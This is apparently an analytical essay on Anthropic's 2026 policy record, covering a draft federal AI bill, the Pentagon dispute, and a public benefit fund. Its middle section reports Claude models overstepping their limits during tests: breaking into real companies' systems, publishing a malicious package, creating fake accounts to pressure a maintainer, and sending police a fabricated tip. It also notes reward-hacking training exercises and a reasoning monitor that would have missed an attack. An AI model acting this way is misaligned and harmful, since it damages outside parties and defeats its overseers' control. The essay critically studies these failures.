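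The payment rule prevents the crudest kind of corruption, in which a company pays only for a favorable report, but the company can still hire a different evaluator the next year. Credit-rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid for the ratings on their own securities and could choose among agencies. Licensing would help, because an evaluator that could lose its license has a reason to be strict even when its customer would prefer otherwise. Amodei had asked for something close to this in his essay.

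The rules on blocking make this weakness more serious. Mowshowitz pointed out that the evaluator a company chooses would probably be the government's only source of information from inside that company. If the evaluator misses a danger or plays it down, Commerce may never learn that it has a case to bring.

Letting states set standards for evaluators, as Cimino promised, would fill part of the gap. But it is a strange remedy for a bill meant to replace state rules with better national ones.

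According to Hashim, the draft never allows the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or to define what makes a model safe. Since the draft would also override state laws, only Congress could tighten the rules. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's request in 2025 that regulators be able to update SB 53, or with Amodei's warning in June about fixed lists of requirements. He distrusted early legislation on the grounds that nobody can predict which risks will matter, and that is also a reason to let a regulator revise the rules.

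### How much harm is enough

The government could seek an order only if there was a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, even if the threat was a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

Cimino defended these figures by saying that Anthropic had taken them directly from California law, that companies would remain liable for smaller harms, and that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds anyway. The figures do match SB 53, but California uses them to decide which risks a company must write about, while the draft uses them to decide when the government may step in. A high threshold does little damage in a disclosure law, because a company that discloses less is still subject to every other law. In an emergency law, the same threshold would keep the government from stepping in to stop an attack that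 would injure 40 people.

Mowshowitz replied that the old thresholds had always been a compromise with an industry that wanted them higher. He thought objections that they were too high had been valid all along, and that safety advocates no longer had to settle for those thresholds after incidents such as the Hugging Face hack.

The draft did not include automated research among the grounds for blocking a model, although Amodei named it in June and now considers it one of the most urgent dangers. It did address automated research elsewhere, and Hashim thought its provisions on this, company security and models that escape containment were meaningful improvements over FRONTIER. In a fair comparison, Anthropic therefore deserves credit for the dangers it chose to cover, even though the draft gave the government less power to act on them. Mowshowitz later wrote that the draft was not clearly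 better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have removed.

### The bills in December

Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised draft, but on November 30 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which contains an early outline for a law. Besides the speed limits and the pacing provision, Amodei proposed risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, described the plan as "a federal floor, not a ceiling", so states could go further than the national rules. If Anthropic keeps to that, it has given up the most disputed part of its October draft a little over six weeks after the leak. But the outline doesn't settle what a judge would need to see before blocking a model, and most of the October draft's problems were in details of that kind.

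Congress has moved in the same direction. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that in early October some Democrats feared Republicans would push through their own AI bill between the election and the new Congress. Democrats then won both chambers and will take control in January. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that Democratic leaders want an AI bill but that the White House may not welcome it.

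According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), there were three serious proposals as of December 4, and none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Trahan's revised version of FRONTIER is the least demanding and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That is much closer to the airplane comparison in Amodei's June essay than Anthropic's own draft was. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities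 grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

Hashim had feared in October that Anthropic's draft would prevent stronger regulation. So far it hasn't, since all three of these bills leave states freer than the draft did. But Anthropic can take little credit, because it was circulating the weaker text in private until someone leaked it, and the stronger bills followed a public backlash and an election.

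## Claude's unauthorized actions and the mistakes Amodei admitted

Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled three items on Calvin's list better: the draft bill, the remark about second place, and a letter to Congress about Claude breaking into other organizations' computers. Anthropic told lawmakers that these incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", but published a different explanation a week later.

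### What Claude did

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack on July 21, 2026, Anthropic decided to look for break-ins of its own. It began searching the records of 141,006 test runs on July 23 and had found three cases by the next day. It published them on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had reached two of the victims by then, and neither had noticed anything.

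All three cases happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Claude did have internet access, which Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributed to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Anthropic was also running the models without its usual safeguards against hacking to measure their full abilities.

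Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target, so it attacked a real company with the same name. In four runs it took login credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Each time, it eventually recognized that the company was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public site from which programmers install code. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

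While gathering records for METR in August, Anthropic discovered a case its July search had missed, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in its own tests. In the most serious case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer didn't accept it, and AISI found no evidence of harm. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reported that Anthropic called this behavior "a severe form of dishonesty".

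On October 9 Anthropic disclosed milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). On websites that included some run by federal, state and local government agencies, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required payment or a token, and submitted a sensitive form, which the Philadelphia police used to collect tips about an unsolved homicide. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was practicing tasks on randomly chosen web pages, wrote in the form that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, though the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the police had marked the tip as spam and never investigated it, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting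 the incident "unacceptable".

| Incident | When it happened | When someone found it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | September 9 |
| Three other models break into three organizations | From April | July 24 | July 30 |
| Mythos 5 acts against outsiders in AISI's tests | July | July 28 | August 4 |
| Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip | July 18 | About two months later | October 9 |

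Anthropic quickly published the July cases, in which it had hacked three outside parties, within a week of finding them. Finding them took much longer, and the January case went unnoticed for about seven months. Representative Greg Casar, who led the congressional inquiry, wrote to Amodei that nothing Anthropic had told him suggested its own systems would ever have caught the cases (Casar, 2026).

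### The letter to Congress

Twenty-two House members asked Anthropic on August 10 what it had done to prevent a repeat, and a slightly larger group wrote to OpenAI, according to The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). Anthropic's August 24 reply contained the sentence about the misconfiguration.

The open connection explains how Claude could attack real companies, but not why it did. Suppose a trainee locksmith is told that every house on a street is part of a film set. The trainee enters the street through an unlocked gate, breaks into a house, finds a family's photographs and a warm dinner on the table, and keeps going. The unlocked gate explains how the trainee got there, and the false story about the film set explains the first break-in. Neither does much to explain why the trainee continued after seeing signs that a family lived there.

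Anthropic argued in July that Claude had been misled, and attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. This was a better explanation than the open connection alone. If it is right, correcting the belief should stop the attacks. Anthropic tested this by restarting Mythos 5 from points partway through its run and changing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the original run, it had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation.

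The false instruction explains more of what Opus 4.7 did. The model assumed it had permission to attack the real company, and it attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it lacked permission.

AISI's case is the hardest to explain as misconfiguration, because AISI had given the models internet access on purpose. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) counted unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5. AISI accepted that its choices had partly enabled this. But when Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

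The letter's denial would have given most members of Congress the wrong impression, because they wanted to know whether the models would respect other people's property. Its one reasonable defense is that it denied only misaligned *goals*, and Anthropic still maintained in September that Claude had pursued nothing beyond its assigned task. But a model can do harm while pursuing an ordinary goal, just as a driver hurrying to work can run over a pedestrian.

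Anthropic corrected that impression in stages. On August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and "two alignment issues": motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On September 9, the company wrote that it should not have made "such strong claims" in July about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own account of them. Ethan Perez, a senior safety researcher at the company, also said the wording to Congress was a mistake and did not reflect Anthropic's best understanding of what had happened.

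Anthropic deserves some credit for the quick reversal, since it published the evidence against its own letter. But the reversal also makes the letter harder to excuse, because Anthropic had already started the follow-up experiments by August 24. The letter mentioned them, though Casar complained that it included very little about the results. Anthropic could have told Congress that it didn't yet know why the models had behaved this way.

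### What Anthropic changed

After the incidents, Anthropic paused its hacking tests and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of its training. It built a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the run and alerts a person. Outside testers who use Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now keep the models off the internet by default, check this before every run, and make sure each exercise has a solution, because a model that can't solve a problem tends to look outside the exercise for an answer.

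Anthropic also asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". When the old sentence turned out to be false, Claude had no instruction to stay offline. The new one still applies if someone leaves a connection open.

These measures mostly contain the behavior. In one simulated exercise, the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic still considers the newer models' rate concerning. It also found that a monitor reading models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. In October, after the false police tip, the company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

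### How OpenAI compares

In July Anthropic emphasized that its incidents differed from OpenAI's. OpenAI's models had used a previously unknown flaw to break out of a sealed test, while Claude had used a connection that was already open. The difference is real, since escaping takes more skill and probably more determination. OpenAI also had an earlier warning. Casar noted that in late May one of OpenAI's teams saw the models communicating without authorization, but nobody escalated it.

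OpenAI's response was at least as strong as Anthropic's. It quarantined the research model involved and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. It published a full technical report on August 26, two weeks before Anthropic's detailed assessment. Rep. Greg Casar told each company that its answer was "insufficient", according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported in early September that both companies were slowing some training and releases but that "neither is stopping".

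AISI's tests allow a more direct comparison. AISI reviewed 122 runs by several companies' models and found unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. If those 122 include the 43 runs by Mythos 5, as seems likely, then Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about 21% of its runs, and all the other models together did so in about 1% of theirs. Bot Mutiny reported that Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI listed and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. This was a single exercise, and Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in other companies' models when they investigated further. Still, on this evidence, Anthropic can't claim that its best model behaved better than its nearest rival's.

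The order of events also fits poorly with the race to the top, because in this case OpenAI disclosed first and Anthropic followed. Companies may still copy each other's good practices, but this case suggests that a company can prompt its rivals to be more careful by having a worse accident.

### What Amodei conceded

Amodei told Calvin that "some of the examples you cite were mistakes by Anthropic". According to Mowshowitz, Amodei said the letter and the other two items "could have been handled better". The headline of Constantin's article quotes him as saying "I take responsibility". He did not accept Calvin's wider point that the list shows what kind of company Anthropic is.

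"Handled better" could mean that the letter was poorly worded or, much more seriously, that the company told Congress something it had reason to doubt. Anthropic's own later findings suggest that the problem was closer to the second.

Amodei seems to think that a fast-moving company will make some mistakes, which is reasonable. A company that checked every public statement until it was certain would say very little, and would have taken far longer than a week to disclose the July break-ins. How much checking is worthwhile depends on how much effort it takes and what it might prevent. Checking the sentence to Congress would have taken almost no effort, since Anthropic's own researchers were already studying the question.

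Speed may have done more damage in training. Anthropic suspects that the incidents were partly due to flawed training exercises that rewarded models for cheating. By the spring it was producing training exercises faster than it could vet them, and when it checked, it flagged more than 10% of those in use. Anthropic froze changes for about a month to fix this, which was a real sacrifice of speed, but it had let the problem grow first. Amodei treats mistakes as an expected result of moving fast, and some of these mistakes affected companies that had never agreed to take part.

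### What would count against him

Amodei hasn't said how many mistakes would be too many, and without a limit his argument would excuse almost any record. A simple count of incidents won't set that limit. In July, Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in more than one run in five. Both figures are correct, but most of the 141,006 runs gave Claude no opportunity to attack anyone. There is also no list of the company's own decisions from which to count mistakes.

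It would be more informative to ask whether the mistakes tend to favor Anthropic. If haste alone caused them, some should make the company look worse than it deserves. The three that Amodei admitted all favored the company, but Calvin chose them because they were damaging, so they aren't a fair sample.

Anthropic later checked its July account of the break-ins thoroughly and found that it had been too favorable. There had been a fourth incident, and Opus 4.7 had deleted records as well as downloading them. In July, Anthropic had suggested that its more advanced models might be behaving better, citing the research model that stopped by itself. When Anthropic replayed that run, the model usually carried on attacking. Mythos 5, which had seemed honestly confused, became the most worrying of the three. The only notable correction that made the events look better was a somewhat milder view of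 Opus 4.7's motives. Early accounts of accidents often understate them because investigators report only what they have found so far. But if Anthropic's next few accounts also turn out too favorable, haste will no longer be a convincing excuse.

Checking this requires people who can see the evidence and don't work for Anthropic. METR is best placed, because its agreement to investigate the incidents gives it wide access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information. AISI caught its own incident within days of the first warning sign, but Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. This was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026).

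In August, Casar's group in Congress asked Anthropic how many times in the past year a Claude model in use inside the company had acted outside its authorized environment, and whether Anthropic had told anyone. Anthropic replied but didn't answer those questions. Representative Lori Trahan called for hearings after the July disclosures, saying that "we can't run AI safety on the honor system", CFO Dive reported.

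In October, after Anthropic disclosed that Claude had acted on government websites, the White House told AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), and to report security incidents, according to Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026). Mandatory reports would give outsiders an incident count that Anthropic doesn't control. But a company can report only what it notices, so such a rule would have produced no report of the January break-in until August.

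## Whether costly choices prove good motives

Amodei admitted three mistakes but also listed nine decisions that he called "very costly to us commercially". Mowshowitz summarized this as a claim that Anthropic sends plenty of costly signals. A costly signal is an act that is evidence of someone's motives because a person without those motives would be less willing to do it. The economist Michael Spence used the idea in 1973 to explain why employers might value a degree even if the student learned nothing useful. Weak students have to work harder than able ones to finish a hard course, so finishing it is a sign of ability.

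A costly choice is evidence of good motives to the extent that a safety-minded company would be more willing to bear the cost than a company that only wanted profit. The cost alone proves very little, since companies also lose money through bad luck and bad judgment.

### How far one act should move anyone

Suppose someone thinks Anthropic is equally likely to be safety-minded or purely profit-seeking, so the odds are 1 to 1. Anthropic then does something that a safety-minded company is three times as likely to do as a purely profit-seeking one. Multiplying the odds by three makes them 3 to 1, or a 75% chance that Anthropic is safety-minded. That is a large change from a single act, but it still leaves a 25% chance that the company is purely profit-seeking.

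The ratio shrinks if the act also wins customers, staff or political favor, because a profit-seeking company would then have reason to do it too. The percentages in this table are invented.

| What the act brings in besides safety | Chance a safety-minded company does it | Chance a profit-seeking company does it | Ratio | Chance the company is safety-minded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 20% | 3 | 75% |
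| Enough to cover part of the cost | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Enough to cover all of it | 60% | 60% | 1 | 50% |

In the last row the act may have been expensive and done a lot of good, but it tells an observer nothing about motive.

Outside pressure has a similar effect. Mowshowitz doesn't think any of the nine decisions were "nefarious schemes", but he suspects circumstances forced several of them. If there was an even chance that something like a computing shortage would have forced any company to do the same, the 60% and 20% in the first row become 80% and 60%. The ratio drops from 3 to about 1.3, and the observer ends up 57% confident instead of 75%. Readers have to make this adjustment separately for each decision.

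The odds should be multiplied once for each act only if the acts are separate pieces of evidence. Multiplying for nine acts with a ratio of three would give odds of almost 20,000 to 1, which nobody should believe, because one business decision could explain all nine. A company that had chosen safety as its brand might delay a model, filter biology questions and turn away Chinese customers for the same commercial reason. After the first few such acts, the rest would be expected under either theory.

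### The dispute with the Department of War

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). So the company had no general objection to military work. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court's opinion as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

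In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26.

The next day Trump announced that the government was canceling the contract, and Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would keep its products out of the department and defense contracts. Hegseth also wanted to bar Anthropic from dealing with any organization that did business with the military, even on unrelated work. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* noted that this exceeded his department's authority and that no other AI company, including Chinese ones, had faced equivalent sanctions. Within hours of the punishment, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's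 measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company. She found that the government had wanted to "make a public example" of Anthropic for its criticism and had no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her order leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying the model, but not to turn a contract dispute into a wider campaign against the seller.

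The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design so that it wouldn't perform national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying the law wasn't aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

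On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (extracts in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not answered by November 20. Morse expected it to agree, because since 2018 the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of defense work, but Judge Lin's order blocks the broader boycott. Most of the practical loss has already happened. In September the Pentagon expected to finish moving its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

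The contract was a small part of what Anthropic risked. Even if the whole $200 million had come in 2026, it would have been less than 1% of the revenue Anthropic had forecast for the year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter, so by then the company was earning roughly the value of the contract every day. The boycott put more at risk, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the military, and Anthropic can't run Claude without companies like them.

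Anthropic might have refused because it misjudged how the government would react, since Hegseth announced the boycott only afterward, but that doesn't explain the following months. From February 27 the company knew what its position could cost, and it could presumably have ended the dispute by accepting the clause. It went to court instead, and it was still fighting after it lost in Washington.

Refusing may also have benefited Anthropic. By early March more than a million people a day were signing up for Claude, though the Center for AI Safety doesn't say that the dispute attracted them. Giving in would also have upset employees who had joined Anthropic because of its principles. But in February nobody could have counted on such benefits to make up for losing a cloud provider. OpenAI signed, which is the closest evidence of what another company would do. It later amended its agreement to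 rule out domestic surveillance, in wording that skeptics found vague. OpenAI is only one rival, and it had less of a reputation for caution to lose. Even so, a ratio of three seems fair for this act, and it may be too low.

The government's own argument supports Anthropic's case. The Pentagon said it feared Anthropic would enforce its limits at a critical moment, and that fear makes sense only if the limits were sincere.

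The act is good evidence that Anthropic means what it says about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but Amodei needs it to show more than that. A company could hold firm on both issues and still build superintelligence too fast, which is what worries Calvin and Coxon.

### The public benefit fund

Anthropic announced its fund on October 18, the day before Calvin's post. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval. The board may choose to add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. At the $380 billion valuation of early 2026, a 5% stake would have been worth $19 billion, far more than the Pentagon contract, and the shares have risen since.

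But it matters who controls the shares. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. Anthropic says it chose this form over a tax-exempt charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to groups of people. It has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. Three days after the announcement, Anthropic still hadn't said who would oversee the fund or who would receive the money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026).

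If Anthropic had given the shares to an independent charity, it would have lost them that day. With a fund it owns, most of the cost comes later, when money leaves the company, and Anthropic has a lot of control over when that happens. A profit-seeking company would find such a promise much easier to make. Anthropic could strengthen its promise by naming independent trustees and setting a minimum amount to give away each year.

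Anthropic deserves credit for separating the fund's giving from the kind that helps sell Claude. In June it launched Claude Corps, which pays fellows to work at nonprofits. Fortune (2026) reported that at least 400 host organizations would each receive $10,000 and free credits to use Claude. The program may be worthwhile, but software companies also use free credits to find future customers. In the October announcement, Anthropic said it would keep activities with "for-profit value", including discounts for nonprofits, inside the company and use the fund for other things. If it does, the fund's spending will be better evidence of motive than Claude Corps is.

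The fund's timing doesn't help much in judging Anthropic's motives, because a company seeking good publicity and a company acting sincerely would both have chosen October. Anthropic announced the fund eight days before it filed publicly for its stock market listing on October 26, and it began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Good publicity is useful to a company about to ask the public for that much money. But a company that sincerely wants to give away part of itself should also do so before it sells shares, so that buyers know what they are getting.

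The founders' personal pledges are a stronger signal. Amodei and his six co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and Anthropic matches shares that employees pledge. Anthropic puts the total, including the new fund, at roughly 20% of the company, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Because the founders would keep only a fifth of their wealth anyway, a 5% dilution costs each of them about 1% of what they own, which is little compared with what they have pledged.

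The fund also has little to do with safety. Anthropic's one example of what it might pay for is help for workers who lose out because of AI. That would be generous and possibly very valuable, but Amodei offered the fund as evidence that his company gives up money to make AI safer. Overall, a ratio between 1 and 1.5 seems about right.

### Votes without money

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the share sale, explains who controls the company. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters but no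 right to Anthropic's profits.

Outside investors therefore can't vote to stop Anthropic from delaying a launch or refusing a contract, which makes it easier for the company to keep making costly choices. Their lack of a vote also makes the founders very hard to remove. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

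This structure exposes a weakness in the simple calculation, which allowed for only two kinds of company. Giving up money helps distinguish people who want safety from people who want to be rich, but it does much less to distinguish either group from people who want power. Founders who give away 80% of their wealth and keep 50.1% of the votes could be idealists who don't trust shareholders with a dangerous technology, or they could want to be in charge of it. None of the nine decisions takes much power away from Anthropic's leaders. Their decisions to support laws come closest, but Calvin complained that the draft bill left the government too weak to overrule companies like theirs.

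Anthropic also seems to have described its sacrifices differently to investors. On October 21, Amodei told the public how much Anthropic had given up for safety. In the filing five days later, as Mowshowitz reads it, the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce it. It said that its business would lose to rivals if it didn't achieve recursive self-improvement, and that it wouldn't pace the frontier alone. Both accounts can be true if the sacrifices were real but small for a company of Anthropic's size. In that case, they are weaker evidence of good motives than Amodei suggested.

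Mowshowitz found one cost that isn't on Amodei's list. He mentioned customers' problems with data retention on Fable 5, which the filing discusses, among the reasons for slower growth in the third quarter. This presumably refers to the 30-day rule for Mythos-class models. A company earns little admiration for a cost it mentions mainly to investors, so such costs are often better evidence of its motives than the ones it advertises. The pause on general releases is also hard to explain as an attempt to make the share sale succeed, because it became public eleven days after the shares began trading.

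### The charge of regulatory capture

The best-known version of the ulterior-motive charge came from David Sacks in October 2025, when he was the White House's adviser on AI. He accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture" strategy based on fear-mongering, and blamed it for a rush of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. Regulatory capture means that a company gets the government to write rules that suit it, usually by burdening its competitors. On this theory, Anthropic supported SB 53 because it expected to benefit commercially.

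Amodei replied that month that SB 53 exempted smaller companies and that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it would make no sense to harm them. This is a good answer about startups, but a weaker one about companies just above the threshold of $500 million in revenue. If compliance cost each large developer $20 million a year, for example, a company with $500 million in revenue would lose 4% of it, while Anthropic would hardly notice. Still, SB 53 is mainly a transparency law, and it's hard to imagine a serious competitor giving up because of it.

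Later critics said the victims were open-source developers and Chinese competitors. Amodei answered in August 2026 that Anthropic had favored policies that help smaller rivals, which is evidence against the older charge. But it doesn't answer Karpf's objection in September to a slowdown directed by the leading company. Such a slowdown could protect the leader even if it also helped small companies far behind it.

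By October 2026 Amodei had stopped answering the accusations one at a time. He is right that a determined critic could find an ulterior motive for each of the nine decisions, and a theory that can explain any decision Anthropic makes isn't worth much. Sacks thought Anthropic was serving itself by asking for too much regulation, while Hashim saw business interests in a draft bill that asked for too little. They could both be right, because a company's interests change as it grows, and weak federal rules that override state laws might suit a leading company well. But anyone who believes both accusations should be able to say what Anthropic would have done if it had been sincere.

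A better test of the charge is to compare Anthropic with companies that have similar commercial interests. If supporting safety laws and export controls were good business, OpenAI should have supported them too. Instead it opposed SB 53 in 2025 and stopped supporting export controls. It also accepted the Pentagon's money. Anthropic's interests aren't identical, because it has a reputation for safety to protect and recruited staff partly on that basis. Still, the comparison suggests that most of these choices looked unprofitable to OpenAI's executives.

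Washington's treatment of the company is also evidence against regulatory capture, since firms that capture their regulators don't usually receive a supply chain designation. Relations improved in June, when Trump said he no longer considered Anthropic a threat, although "a week ago, maybe" he had. Burg (2026) reported in *Trump Says He No Longer Views Anthropic as National Security Threat* that Trump credited Amodei's quick response to the order on Fable 5. Anthropic gained favor by complying, but the designation stayed in place.

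### Weighing one list against another

Amodei said that his nine items "far outweigh" Calvin's nine. Each man chose his list to make a case, so neither list is a fair sample of what Anthropic did in a year. Calvin could have added the release of Mythos 5.1 without testing by Britain's AI Security Institute, and Amodei could have added the founders' pledges. A fair sample would require choosing the kinds of decision before looking at the results, then examining every major model release, every bill Anthropic lobbied on and every change to its safety policy.

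The lists also measure different things. Amodei's covers the revenue and goodwill Anthropic lost, while Calvin's is mostly about what other people might suffer if Anthropic builds too fast or weakens the rules. Anthropic's losses can't outweigh those harms unless they did some good. The refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, for example, was expensive but did rather little to keep powerful AI from China. Publishing a safety technique that every rival adopts might cost almost nothing and do a great deal of good. The losses are useful evidence about motive, but to weigh good against harm, Amodei would need to compare results.

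Even comparing results is difficult when catastrophe is possible. If Anthropic's speed raised the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, that would mean 8 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive. No fund for displaced workers makes up for that, and the people exposed to the risk never agreed to the exchange. Nobody knows whether the true figure is higher, or zero, or whether Anthropic lowers the risk overall. Amodei can fairly argue that the Mythos delay or the biology safeguards offset some added danger, to the extent that they prevent deaths of the same kind. The fund and the Pentagon dispute don't offset it because they barely change the chance of losing control of AI, though they may be evidence of his character.
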